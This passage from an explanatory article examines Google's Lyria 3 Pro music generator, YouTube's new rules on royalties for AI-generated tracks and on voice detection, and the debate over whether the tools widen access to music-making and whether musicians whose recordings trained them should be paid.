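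Enders Analysis called YouTube "a sleeping giant" in AI music a month before Google released Lyria 3 Pro. Google already had the model, the listeners and the contracts with rights holders. A start-up has to obtain all three, and labels can refuse to sign a contract with it.

### YouTube's new rules for AI music

On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced two things the music industry wanted: it would exclude fully AI-generated tracks from the royalties funded by subscriptions, and it could detect AI imitations of singers' voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). All three major labels support the voice detection tool, according to *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts* (Boles, 2026).

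YouTube's payment rule is stricter than Deezer's in one respect, because YouTube will pay nothing from subscriptions for a fully AI-generated song even if real people listen to it. Such songs can still earn advertising revenue, Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*.

Google sells Lyria 3 Pro as a tool for making complete songs, but a track generated entirely with it would earn no share of subscription royalties on Google's own YouTube Music. A songwriter who writes her own lyrics might still qualify, because Boles describes the rule as covering only tracks that AI generated entirely.

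Neither measure affects training. The labels' support for the voice detector shows that they agree with YouTube about impersonation, but not necessarily about Lyria.

### The argument for wider access

Supporters of music generators say the tools let people make songs without years of training or an expensive studio. Ladegaillerie believes they will "democratize creativity" and lead to new forms of powerful music. His company distributes music, so it would benefit if more people released songs.

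Scott Smith, a semi-retired former US Navy public affairs officer, never mastered an instrument but runs an AI band, Pulse Empire, inspired by 1980s synthesiser groups. In Value the Markets' *The success of AI music creators sparks debate on future of music*, he compares AI with the many other tools that producers use to improve recordings without listeners noticing. Other users point to the early hostility to drum machines and synthesisers, which musicians later adopted widely.

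The comparison is only partly convincing. With a drum machine, someone still has to write the song and decide what the drums play, whereas Lyria 3 Pro can write the melody, the words and every instrumental part from a one-sentence prompt. But people can use it for only some of this work, as Spielburg did, and a user who writes the lyrics and plans each section makes many of a songwriter's decisions.

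Few companies could offer this access on Google's scale. The Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users when Lyria 3 came out, according to Music Business Worldwide, and by May people could make full-length songs in it without a subscription. Someone who wants a song for a friend's birthday benefits from this, and probably wouldn't have hired a musician.

Wider access doesn't require training on music without a specific licence, though. Suno v6 gives beginners much the same ability, was trained partly on licensed music, and beats Lyria 3 Pro in blind listening tests. Licensing may still raise prices or restrict what users can do with their songs, as the download limits show. Critics could accept a tool that lets everyone make music and still ask Google to pay the musicians whose recordings it used to train the tool.
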